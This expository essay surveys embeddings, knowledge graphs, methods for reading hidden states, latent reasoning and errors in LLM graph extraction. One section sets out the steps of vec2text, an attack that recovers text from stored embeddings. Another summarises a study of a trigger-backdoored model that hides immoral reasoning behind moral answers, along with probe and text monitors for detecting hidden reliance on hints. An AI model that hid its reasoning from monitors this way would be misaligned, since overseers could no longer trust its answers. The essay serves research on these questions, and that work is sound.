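Clavié and colleagues' results on LIMIT suggest that the failing models already compute much of the information needed for the task. Contriever, an older single-vector model, improved greatly when the researchers matched features of its token vectors as if they were keywords. BM25 in the table is a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

| Method | What it compares | Recall@100 on LIMIT |
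|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Words | 96% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | One vector per token | 87% |
| Contriever with extracted features | Features of token vectors | 73% |
| Contriever as normally used | One vector per text | 5% |

A very long single vector can also do well on LIMIT. *Beyond the Geometric Curse* (2026) reports 93.9% with vectors of 32,768 numbers, which a fixed formula computes from short strings of letters. The method matches spelling, much as a keyword search does, which suits LIMIT's questions.

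Weller and colleagues showed how much keyword methods depend on exact word matches. They replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, so that a search for "glasses" might have to find "spectacles". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, putting it below most of the single-vector models, while the Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. The technician looking for "boilers taken back by the maker" has the same problem, because the search and the document use different words.

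### Storing a graph as vectors

Knowledge-graph embeddings try to add this flexibility to triples. The best-known early method, TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives every entity and every relation a vector, and trains them so that

subject + relation ≈ object

In a made-up two-dimensional example, heater H2 is at (1, 2), "contains" is (2, −1) and valve V7 is at (3, 1). Adding "contains" to H2 gives exactly (3, 1), so the triple "H2 contains V7" fits. The reversed triple, "V7 contains H2", gives (3, 1) + (2, −1) = (5, 0), which is about 4.5 away from H2. Unlike the cosine between two names' vectors, this distance depends on both the relation and its direction.

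The benefit is that the model can guess facts missing from the graph, which is called link prediction. Suppose heater H3 shares a factory and most of its other parts with H2, so training places it at (1.1, 2). Adding the vector for "contains" gives (3.1, 1), which is only 0.1 from V7, so the model predicts that H3 also contains V7. Someone may have forgotten to record this, or H3 may have a different valve.

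If H2 contains both valve V7 and pump P1, simple addition requires H2 + contains to equal both, so V7 and P1 end up at the same point. The model then cannot represent that Acme supplies one but not the other. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) describes such translation models as fast and interpretable but generally unable to represent every graph.

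Their own results concern a different family of models, which combine the subject and relation into one vector h and score each possible object by the dot product h · o, where o is the object's vector. Let c be the largest number of objects that any subject–relation pair has in the graph. Then 2c + 1 dimensions are enough to give every true triple a positive score and every false one a negative score. This follows from the earlier polynomial, with objects in place of documents. In the three-triple graph, each pair has one object, so c = 1 and three dimensions are enough. If H2 contained 40 parts, c would be 40 and 81 dimensions would be enough.

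Real graphs have pairs with far more objects. In FB15k-237, a common test graph with 14,541 entities, one pair has 4,364 objects, so 8,729 dimensions are enough. Badreddine and colleagues lower this to 1,185 by ordering the entities so that objects of the same pair are next to each other. For ogbl-biokg, a biomedical graph, the same step lowers the number from 58,657 to 6,051. Fewer dimensions may also be enough, and training may fail to find the right vectors even when they exist, as with the query vectors on LIMIT.

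In practice, models use a few hundred or a thousand dimensions and make some errors. Badreddine and colleagues measured the average of 1/rank of the correct entity, which is 1 if that entity always comes first. With 1,000 dimensions, a standard model scored 0.80 on ogbl-biokg, and replacing its single output layer with a mixture of four raised the score to 0.84.

A person can compare the line (heater H2, contains, valve V7) with the parts list and delete it if it is wrong. Training replaces that line with vectors for H2, V7 and "contains", which together encode the fact and also affect every other triple they appear in. The model scores any combination of subject, relation and object, and the score does not show whether the triple was in the original graph. If the manufacturer recalled H3 and a program passed the predicted triple to the recall rule, the rule would implicate Acme even though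 the triple was only a guess.

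## Reading vectors back into words

Suppose the company deletes its files and keeps only their embeddings. Nobody can read the numbers directly, but programs can learn to turn an embedding back into the words it came from. A thief who copied the embeddings could therefore often recover short texts.

### From an embedding to its text

The best-known of these programs is vec2text, which Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023. An attacker needs a stored vector and access to the model that produced it, so that they can embed texts of their own. The attack then goes like this:

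1. The attacker embeds millions of texts and trains a language model, the inverter, to write each text from its vector. Given the stored vector, the inverter produces a first guess, perhaps "Acme sells valves".
2. The attacker embeds the guess.
3. They subtract the guess's vector from the stored one.
4. A second language model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess, perhaps "Acme supplies valve V1".
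5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the guess's vector stops getting closer to the stored one.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, write the corrector's input as

(e, ê, e − ê, w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

where e is the stored vector, ê is the guess's vector and the w's stand for the words of the guess. Small networks first convert the three vectors into a form that the corrector can read alongside words.

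Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in their best setting. Seputis and colleagues reproduced the main results but found that recovery depends heavily on text length. They even recovered some passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. Adding random noise to the stored vectors or storing their numbers less precisely (quantization) made recovery harder. Quantization also preserved the quality of search results.

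In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained the same kind of attack on two commercial embedding models and on GTR-base, an older open one. They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed the attack at most five corrections. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces.

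| Embedding model | Health-related instructions | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% |

These rates are far below 92%, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR-base, one of the two models in the original study, gave the lowest rates here, and the studies used different texts and search settings. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that the health texts, which were questions rather than patient records, may have been easier to recover because of repeated phrasing such as "What are the symptoms of…". Each result also comes from a single training run, so small differences between the models mean little.

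Many of the inexact guesses were close. On a scale from 0 to 100 that compares words in context, guesses at prose scored between 87 and 98, and guesses at short pieces of computer code scored between 47 and 68. But "Acme supplies valve V1" would score well against "Acme supplies valve V7", even though it names the wrong valve. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers.

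An attacker can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stored vector. The exact original should produce the same vector, apart from rounding. High similarity without a match is weaker evidence, because texts with opposite meanings can also score high, as Frias's drug instructions did.

Longer texts need a different method. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) attached a small network to the language model Llama 3.1 8B so that the model could take the embedding of a clinical-trial abstract as if it were a word in its prompt. They trained it on about 190,000 abstracts to write out the whole abstract, write one section of it, summarise it in plain language, or list what two abstracts had in common and how they differed. The embeddings of the rewritten abstracts had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with those of the originals, compared with 0.82 for the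 best version of vec2text.

The model also writes plausible abstracts from vectors that don't come from any text. Ondov and colleagues made such vectors by mixing the embeddings of real trials, or by shifting one embedding along a direction for the patients' age or sex. They consider this ability useful because it helps people explore what the embeddings represent. This ability is a hazard for someone trying to recover a lost file, because the model can fluently describe a trial that never took place. The system's owner could measure how often the output is wrong by embedding texts they still have and comparing the results with them fact by fact.

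Recovering a text doesn't explain why its vector lies close to another. Even if an attacker recovered both the question about the supplier and the recall notice word for word, they couldn't explain the similarity of 0.96, and neither could the company when it still had the files. The score is a sum over the dimensions, in this case 0.48 + 0.48 + 0, and nobody has named the dimensions. ctELM can list features that two texts share, but a listed feature may have contributed nothing to the score, because the model learned to write such lists by imitating another language model's answers. One could test a feature by removing it from one of the texts, embedding the text again and seeing whether the similarity falls.

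### Reading hidden states

An embedding model returns one vector for a whole text, while a language model computes a hidden state for every token in every layer. Researchers can translate these states into words in several ways, each of which can fail in a different way.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and answers one question about it. In the simplest kind the answer is a probability,

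p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose they want to know whether a model has registered that a product is under recall. They collect hidden states from texts about recalled and other products, and fit w and b to separate the two groups. If w = (0, 3) and b = −4, a hidden state of (0.5, 2) gives σ(2), or about 0.88, so the probe's answer is "probably recalled".

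The probe might have learned to detect something other than recalls. If all the recall notices in the examples were formal letters, it may detect formality, which researchers could check by testing it on formal invoices and casual remarks about recalls. Even if the probe detects recalls accurately, that shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state along the direction w and see whether the answer changes.

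The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It takes the matrix that turns a model's final hidden state into token scores and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If "V7" gets the highest score after layer 20 of 60, the model may already have identified the valve. But earlier layers may encode information differently from the final layer, so the top-scoring tokens can also be meaningless.

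Anthropic's Jacobian lens is designed to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get a rough translation from an earlier layer to the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the tables at some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar hidden states, computes a table for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In their preliminary tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did.

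All these lenses produce lists of tokens. The list "recall, valve, Acme" doesn't show who supplied what, so a reader has to infer the relation. The tokens may also suggest a process that isn't taking place. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which readings from the Jacobian lens suggested a strategy, but interventions on the corresponding directions did not support that interpretation.

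To get whole sentences, researchers can insert a hidden state into a language model's prompt and ask for a description, or train a separate decoder to write one. Such a decoder can invent things, as ctELM can, or ignore the hidden state altogether. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026), a decoder tested on commonsense questions wrote variations of the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every state. That failure is easy to see, but a decoder that writes varied and sensible descriptions needs a stricter test. If it describes a state as "the valve is V7", replacing that state with one it describes as "the valve is V9" should change the model's answer from Acme to Bolt.

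### Can people understand single neurons?

Reading the vectors would be simpler if the network's parts had clear meanings. The feed-forward step in each layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the hidden state. If one neuron stood for recalls and another for valves, people could label the neurons and see which were active.

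For years most researchers thought there was no hope of reading vectors back into words. One neuron in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to rewrite hidden states as combinations of features that mix fewer concepts.

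In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributed the difference to better tools and newer models.

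According to the essay, the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron at first responded to the letters "iy". It later responded to "diy" and then to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those letters are never adjacent. Cammarata regards this as a single job that branched out, but a stricter judge might count two.

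Other studies support parts of the argument. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested keeping only the most active neurons for each token and setting the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9% with 320 of 4,096 neurons left in the parts of the network that the model had selected for each token.

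Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely when the text is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. An automated description of its activations doesn't mention John. Someone using that description could discover that it was incomplete by switching the neuron off and seeing which words became less likely.

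The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% therefore measure different things. A neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still have several uses across a large collection of texts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Even if every neuron had a readable label, there would be too many for anyone to follow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed 23 open models the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. At only 320 neurons per layer, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 per token, or 12.8 million for an input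 of 1,000 tokens, which is close to the number of lines in the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Labels such as "recall" are also not statements, so a list of them has no premises or conclusions to check.

Another objection is that researchers test their labels on ordinary text, and a label that predicts a neuron's activity there may fail in unfamiliar situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work on neurons but points out that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in such situations.

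Neurons can be useful even when people can't fully explain them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons selected by their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this practical direction. It used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built up from understandable components, but it now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude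 Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Methods for reading hidden states have therefore become more urgent.

### Reasoning that never becomes words

Some researchers train models to leave out written steps on purpose. Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes one part of the loop that produces text. Normally the model picks a token, and that token's vector becomes the next input. Coconut skips the choice and feeds the last hidden state straight back:

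- written reasoning: hidden state → token → token's vector → next input
- Coconut: hidden state → next input

After a fixed number of such steps, often six, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer.

Coconut might help the model by preserving information about close alternatives. Suppose the vector for "Acme" is (1, 0), the vector for "Bolt" is (0, 1) and the hidden state is (0.7, 0.6). If the model uses the same vectors to read and write tokens, as many models do, each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, which gives 0.7 for Acme and 0.6 for Bolt. A model that writes its reasoning picks Acme and passes on (1, 0), which no longer shows that Bolt came close. Coconut passes on (0.7, 0.6) instead, and it also avoids the extra work of writing the steps out.

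Coconut's training begins with examples of written reasoning, then replaces the first step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on. Only the remaining text counts towards the loss, so training doesn't require a hidden state to represent the step it replaced. CODI, a related method, trains one model to solve problems both with and without written steps, and to have a similar internal state just before the answer either way. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to write out the step corresponding to each hidden state.

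Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, compared Coconut-style latent states with the hidden states of an equivalent model that wrote out its steps. A linear map from the latent states predicted the other model's states far better than the unchanged latent states did. When they applied the model's output layer to the latent states, as the logit lens does, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

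They also intervened on the states:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early state towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early state to make the right answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent states from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written steps from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that latent states are compressed but faithful encodings of reasoning steps. Inserted latent states moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written steps, which they take as evidence that the states carry a reusable plan. I don't think the table supports so strong a conclusion.

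Removing every latent state left about nine in ten answers unchanged, and inserting foreign states changed almost none. The nudges had more effect, but the researchers calculated them from the known right answer. This effect shows that a state can influence the answer, but not that it contains a reasoning step.

### Patterns with and without influence

A decoded step could be a by-product of training that the model never uses. Aswal and colleagues tested this by comparing Coconut and CODI with models that lacked the supposed cause of the pattern. They trained small GPT-2 models on arithmetic word problems and on questions that require following links through a graph. One control, pause-as-thought, went through Coconut's training stages but used fixed, learned tokens instead of feeding hidden states back into the model. Another kept Coconut's feedback loop but shuffled the training stages.

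Hao and colleagues reported that Coconut seemed to search a graph breadth-first, keeping several branches open at first and then settling on the right one. They inferred this from the probabilities the model assigned to candidate nodes after each latent step. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in Coconut, but also in pause-as-thought, which has no loop. The pattern was reversed in the model with the mixed-up stages, yet that model still answered 96% of the questions correctly.

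The second pattern came from arithmetic problems. To find how long John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, a solver first computes 3 × 400 = 1,200 pages and then 1,200 / 20 = 60 days. Earlier studies had applied the logit lens to CODI's latent states and found intermediate results like 1,200, which suggested that the model used the states as a scratchpad. But pause-as-thought produced more states that matched intermediate results than CODI did, while solving fewer problems. In every model, later states also corresponded poorly to the later steps of the written solution.

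Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps from the trained models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Model | Graph questions | Steps removed | Arithmetic | Steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed up | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

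On the graph questions, Coconut's states contained a clear search pattern, but the model did just as well without them. On arithmetic, removing the states lowered its score by 28 percentage points, so they mattered there. The model with the mixed-up stages did better at arithmetic without the states.

Removal can mislead, because a model may fall back on another route to the answer when the usual one is missing. The researchers therefore also ran each model on a second problem with a different answer, inserted hidden states from the first problem and measured how far the output returned to the original:

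effect = 1 − D_inserted / D_second

D_second is the distance between the outputs for the first and second problems, and D_inserted is the distance that remains after the insertion. If the distance falls from 2 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75. For graph questions, inserting the latent states had no effect in any model. For arithmetic, in Coconut, its mixed-up variant and CODI, inserting all the latent states together had the strongest effect of any insertion.

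Even the unused states could have some effect on answers. When the researchers greatly amplified the few directions to which the loss was most sensitive, Coconut and pause-as-thought changed their answers to graph questions more often than when they amplified random directions equally. Aswal and colleagues conclude that a state's influence is a matter of degree. However, they amplified directions up to a hundredfold, and they acknowledge that interventions can push a model into states it wouldn't normally reach. Their models were also small and used only six latent steps.

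These experiments test decoded patterns better than those of Chang and colleagues, who compared their decodings with unmapped vectors and random guesses but not with a model trained without the loop. Latent states may still be useful, but researchers need to test a readable pattern in them with a matched control and an intervention before calling it an explanation of how the model works.

### Monitoring without a written trace

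Sometimes a monitor only needs to know whether something is wrong, not what the model is reasoning about. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a small Coconut-style model on 10,000 social situations with two trigger words. Training paired the first trigger with immoral reasoning but a moral answer. With that trigger alone, 91.7% of the answers were moral, close to the 94.2% with no trigger, so a reader of the answers would notice little. When the second trigger was added, 87.6% of the answers were immoral.

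Ramjee trained probes to distinguish latent states with both triggers from those with only the second, then tested them on distinguishing the first trigger alone from no trigger. The probes were right 89.4% of the time at the first latent step and 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% by chance. Ramjee explains this as the model planning something immoral early and suppressing it later.

The probe's success could also be explained more simply if it detects leftover traces of the first trigger word, which was present on only one side of each comparison. Those traces might fade over six steps just as a plan would. One could distinguish the two explanations by training the model with a third, harmless trigger and checking whether the probe reacts to that too.

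Ferreira and colleagues compared latent and written reasoning directly. They gave models questions with and without a correct hint, such as "I think the answer is 1020". A model counted as relying on the hint if its answer changed to the hinted one when the hint was present. The monitors saw only the version with the hint and had to judge whether the hint had changed the answer. The researchers started with the same one-billion-parameter Llama model for all the models and trained each further to rely on hints at a range of rates.

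In mathematics, a model's written reasoning often revealed that it had relied on the hint. Its answer contradicted its last calculation in 79% of hint-driven cases and 4% of others. The difference was smaller on commonsense questions, where a model can usually find plausible support for whatever it has picked. There, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in 26% of hint-driven cases and 7% of others. The monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a random hint-driven answer above a random other one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score rose from 0.68 to 0.82 when the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from unrelated questions.

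Translating latent states with the logit lens improved monitoring in mathematics, where a monitor trained on the translations did about as well as one trained on written reasoning. On commonsense questions, the translations were mostly unreadable and didn't help. SIM-CoT's decoder didn't improve monitoring on either task, although it was trained specifically to put latent steps into words.

Probes on the hidden states at the answer did best in most comparisons. The table gives scores on datasets the monitors had not trained on. The text monitors read the model's written output, which is only the answer in the first three rows.

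| Reasoning | Maths: text | Maths: probe | Commonsense: text | Commonsense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| CODI (latent) | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT (latent) | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to hidden states matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. Their evidence covers one small model and a single kind of behaviour, which they had partly trained into it. It also shows that a successful monitor may reveal little about reasoning, since the best probe on the new commonsense questions was for the model that produced no intermediate steps for it to read.

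A probe can fail without any visible sign. The SIM-CoT probe scored about 0.78 on commonsense questions like those in its training data, but was barely better than guessing on questions from the new dataset. It still returned a probability for every answer, so only a comparison with labelled examples from that dataset could reveal the failure.

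## How language models extract graphs of facts, and where they err

Companies seldom keep their knowledge as triples. They keep manuals, letters and delivery notes, and someone has to turn these into a graph before a rule can run on it. Suppose the recall case arrives as this passage:

> Core supplied valve V7 until 2024. Acme GmbH supplies it now. The valve is part of heater H2, which the manufacturer has recalled. Bolt supplies valve V9, which is part of heater H3. ACME has a warehouse in Ulm. A dealer alleges that the manufacturer has also recalled H3.

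A careful person would write eight triples and add a note to two of them:

```
1  (Core,       supplies,       valve V7)   until 2024
2  (Acme,       supplies,       valve V7)
3  (heater H2,  contains,       valve V7)
4  (heater H2,  has status,     recalled)
5  (Bolt,       supplies,       valve V9)
6  (heater H3,  contains,       valve V9)
7  (Acme,       warehouse in,   Ulm)
8  (heater H3,  has status,     recalled)   alleged by a dealer
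```

A language model may produce this list from a single prompt. For longer texts, developers usually have a program split the text and a model extract entities and relations. Further steps merge duplicate names, fit the relations to an agreed vocabulary and attach a source to each triple. A mistake at any stage can change which firm the recall rule implicates.

### Splitting and extracting

Programs split documents because models tend to lose information in long inputs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, gave models three sentences at a time, along with the previous three as context. Without that context, splitting our passage after its first sentence would leave the "it" in "Acme GmbH supplies it now" with nothing to refer to. The model might then omit triple 2, and the rule would implicate only Core, the former supplier.

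*SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by having the model first write questions and answers about the whole document. Each answer uses names instead of pronouns so that it makes sense on its own, and the model then extracts triples from each question-answer pair. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model list the entities first and then the relations between them. This keeps names consistent, but the graph can easily lose an entity that is missing from the list. When Choi and colleagues added an entity-first step to their method, the share of test facts that GPT-4o's graphs preserved fell from 89.3% to 76.9%.

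Models also invent links. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) describes triples that connect two names only because they occur in the same sentence. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that linked Mozart to Salzburg as a "notable work" instead of his place of birth. If a model wrote (Bolt, supplies, valve V7) from our passage, the recall rule would implicate Bolt.

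### Merging names

The passage calls the same firm "Acme GmbH" and "ACME". KGGen first converts everything to lower case, but "acme gmbh" and "acme" are still separate nodes. It then shows a language model the list of entities and asks for one group of names that mean the same thing. A second call to the model confirms or rejects the group, and this repeats until the model finds no more groups. In one graph, KGGen merged "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses". Mo and colleagues acknowledge that it still merges too much in some places and too little in others.

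If a program merges too few names for the same thing, facts about that thing stay unconnected. A parts list might call the valve "V7 valve", and the rule would then fail to connect it with the supplier of "valve V7". *Less is More* (2025) argues that without merging, searching a graph built from separate texts has no advantage over an ordinary text search.

Chen and colleagues found that a graph can score highly for accuracy while its facts remain mostly disconnected. They had seven models build graphs from research papers on children's mental well-being. GPT-5.4 received the highest accuracy score for its first round of triples, 4.83 out of 5, but in the part of the data analysed for structure, its largest connected group contained only 0.4% of the nodes. Many nodes were long phrases that seldom recurred in the same words, such as a description of the association between a baby's television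 viewing and later cognitive skills. Splitting such phrases and linking them to broader concepts raised the largest group's share of nodes from 0.4% to 2.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 15.9% to 73.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some connections may be spurious, however, so a more connected graph isn't always better.

A program can also merge names that refer to different things. Many programs use embeddings to pick names that might be duplicates, and "valve V7" and "valve V9" differ by one character. If a program merges them, heater H2 appears to contain a valve that Bolt supplies, so the rule implicates Bolt as well as Acme. The mistake affects every triple about either valve. *AutoOntic* (Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues, 2026) first limits comparisons to names of the same or closely related types, which keeps Paris the city apart from Paris the person but would not separate V7 from V9, because both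 are valves. It then groups names whose embeddings are similar enough and uses a language model to decide whether to merge each group.

### A fixed or an open vocabulary

A schema lists the types of entity and relation that a graph may use, and often which entity types each relation may connect. The model has to choose from this list if the schema is fixed, but can write whatever relation seems to fit if it is open.

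Open extraction follows the text more closely, but it may produce "supplies", "delivers" and "is vendor of" from different documents. A reader then has to work out whether these mean different things, and a rule that looks for "supplies" will miss the others. A fixed schema uses one word throughout, which makes a large graph easier to read and query, but the list may lack a suitable word or the model may choose the wrong one. Either approach can produce triples that are easy to read but wrong. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction* reports that a model using a fixed schema labelled the link between Lyon and the Rhône department "country". In *A Unified Benchmark for Evaluating Knowledge Graph Construction Methods* (2026), a graph built by open extraction with KGGen contained the claim that a laboratory method "solves" cell survival, when the method measures it.

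Fitting relations to a schema can also reverse them. In the passage, the valve "is part of" the heater, while the recall rule uses "contains". A program that changes the relation without swapping the two names produces (valve V7, contains, heater H2). The rule then matches no part in the recalled heater and implicates nobody. AutoOntic has a language model label each wording as forward or inverted, then swaps the two names wherever the wording is inverted. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which a model compares each triple with a plain-language description of it. If the two disagree, the program discards all of the document's triples with that relation, including any correct ones.

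Rules about types catch some reversals. If only companies can supply things, a program can reject (valve V7, supplies, Acme), but the same rule won't catch (Bolt, supplies, valve V7), which is false but has the right types.

Newer systems build a schema from the text to try to get the benefits of both kinds. AutoOntic extracts triples freely, merges similar relations and types, and arranges the types in a hierarchy. Chepurova and colleagues compared the result with hand-made schemas based on Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. AutoOntic's types for subjects and objects matched exactly in 54–59% of cases, and most of the others were only broader or narrower. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes several other systems whose schemas grow along with the graph.

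Merging similar relations in a graph can remove meaning. In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines, and experts reviewed which relations to merge. They kept "indicated for" and "contraindicated for" separate but treated "may lead to" and "leads to" as the same relation. The merged graph is easier to search, but a reader can no longer distinguish a possible effect from a regular one.

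### Dates, conditions and allegations

A plain triple has no place for "until 2024", so the rule implicates Core even if the company asks about heaters built in 2025. Triple 8 omits "alleged" and so records a dealer's claim as a fact, which leads the rule to implicate Bolt.

*ATOM* (2025) adds a start and an end time to every triple, so the first fact becomes (Core, supplies, valve V7, unknown, 2024). If another text gives the start date, the program combines the two facts. AutoOntic and its predecessor, *Wikontic* (2025), attach qualifiers such as a date or a place to a triple. But a qualifier changes the conclusion only if the rule has a condition that uses it. The recall rule would also need to require that the firm supplied the valve when the factory built the heater.

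In medicine, a lost condition can turn advice for some patients into advice for everyone. Hu and colleagues had experts label 1,888 triples from a newer edition of the guidelines and sort the 859 wrong ones by type:

| Error | Share of wrong triples |
|---|---|
| The source contradicts the triple or doesn't support it | 58.2% |
| Wrong or badly delimited entity | 21.1% |
| Imprecise relation | 10.8% |
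| Lost condition | 6.6% |
| Reversed relation | 3.3% |

### Why missing facts are hard to notice

Researchers measure false and missing triples separately:

precision = correct triples in the graph / all triples in the graph

recall = facts from the text that are in the graph / all facts in the text

Suppose a model writes six of the eight triples correctly, leaves out triples 3 and 8, and adds one false triple, (Bolt, supplies, valve V7). Its precision is 6/7, or about 86%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%.

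A reviewer can check the false triple by searching the text for support and finding none. Triple 3, which places the valve in heater H2, is missing from the graph, so the reviewer has no line to check. The recall rule returns nothing, as it would if the heater contained no supplied parts. To find the omission, someone has to read the text and look for each of its facts in the graph.

Omissions also compound when an answer needs several facts. If a graph contains 90% of the facts in a text and the omissions are independent, it will contain all three facts needed for the recall question about 73% of the time (0.9³).

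Different models omit different facts. Hu and colleagues ran GPT-4, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus on the same guidelines and kept 15,636 triples after expert review. The three models had found only 937 of these in common. Some of the disagreement may come from wording, but a person who saw only one model's graph could not have told what the others had found. Agreement between models doesn't prove accuracy. In the test on the newer edition, which used a partly different set of three models, 82 of the 859 wrong triples came from all three.

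### How much of a text survives

Mo and colleagues introduced a benchmark named MINE, now a common way to compare extraction methods. A language model wrote its 100 articles, each about 1,000 words long, and people verified 15 facts from each. For every fact, a program finds the nodes in the extracted graph whose embeddings are most similar to the fact's, and collects everything within two links of them. A language model then judges whether the fact follows from this part of the graph. The score is the percentage of facts that pass.

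| Study | Model that built the graph | KGGen | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.1% | KGGen, 66.1% |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 66.4% | SocraticKG, 89.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | SocraticKG, 96.3% |
| Chepurova and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | AutoOntic, 88.0% |

Every study found that its own method did best. The scores depend heavily on the model and the set-up. SocraticKG reached only 73.4% with the small model Qwen2.5 7B, while *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026) reports 89% for its own system with a model of the same name and size but a different embedding model. Chepurova and colleagues also put all 100 articles into one graph, whereas the other two studies in the table built a separate graph for each article.

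MINE tests recall more than precision. A graph could contain every fact and thousands of false ones and still score 100%, as long as the false ones didn't disrupt the search or mislead the judge. The judge can also be lenient. For example, it accepted KGGen's graph as support for the fact that decentralization gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. The sample of relevant triples that Mo and colleagues print describes cryptocurrencies as decentralized and as providing control over funds, but no triple in it connects the two.

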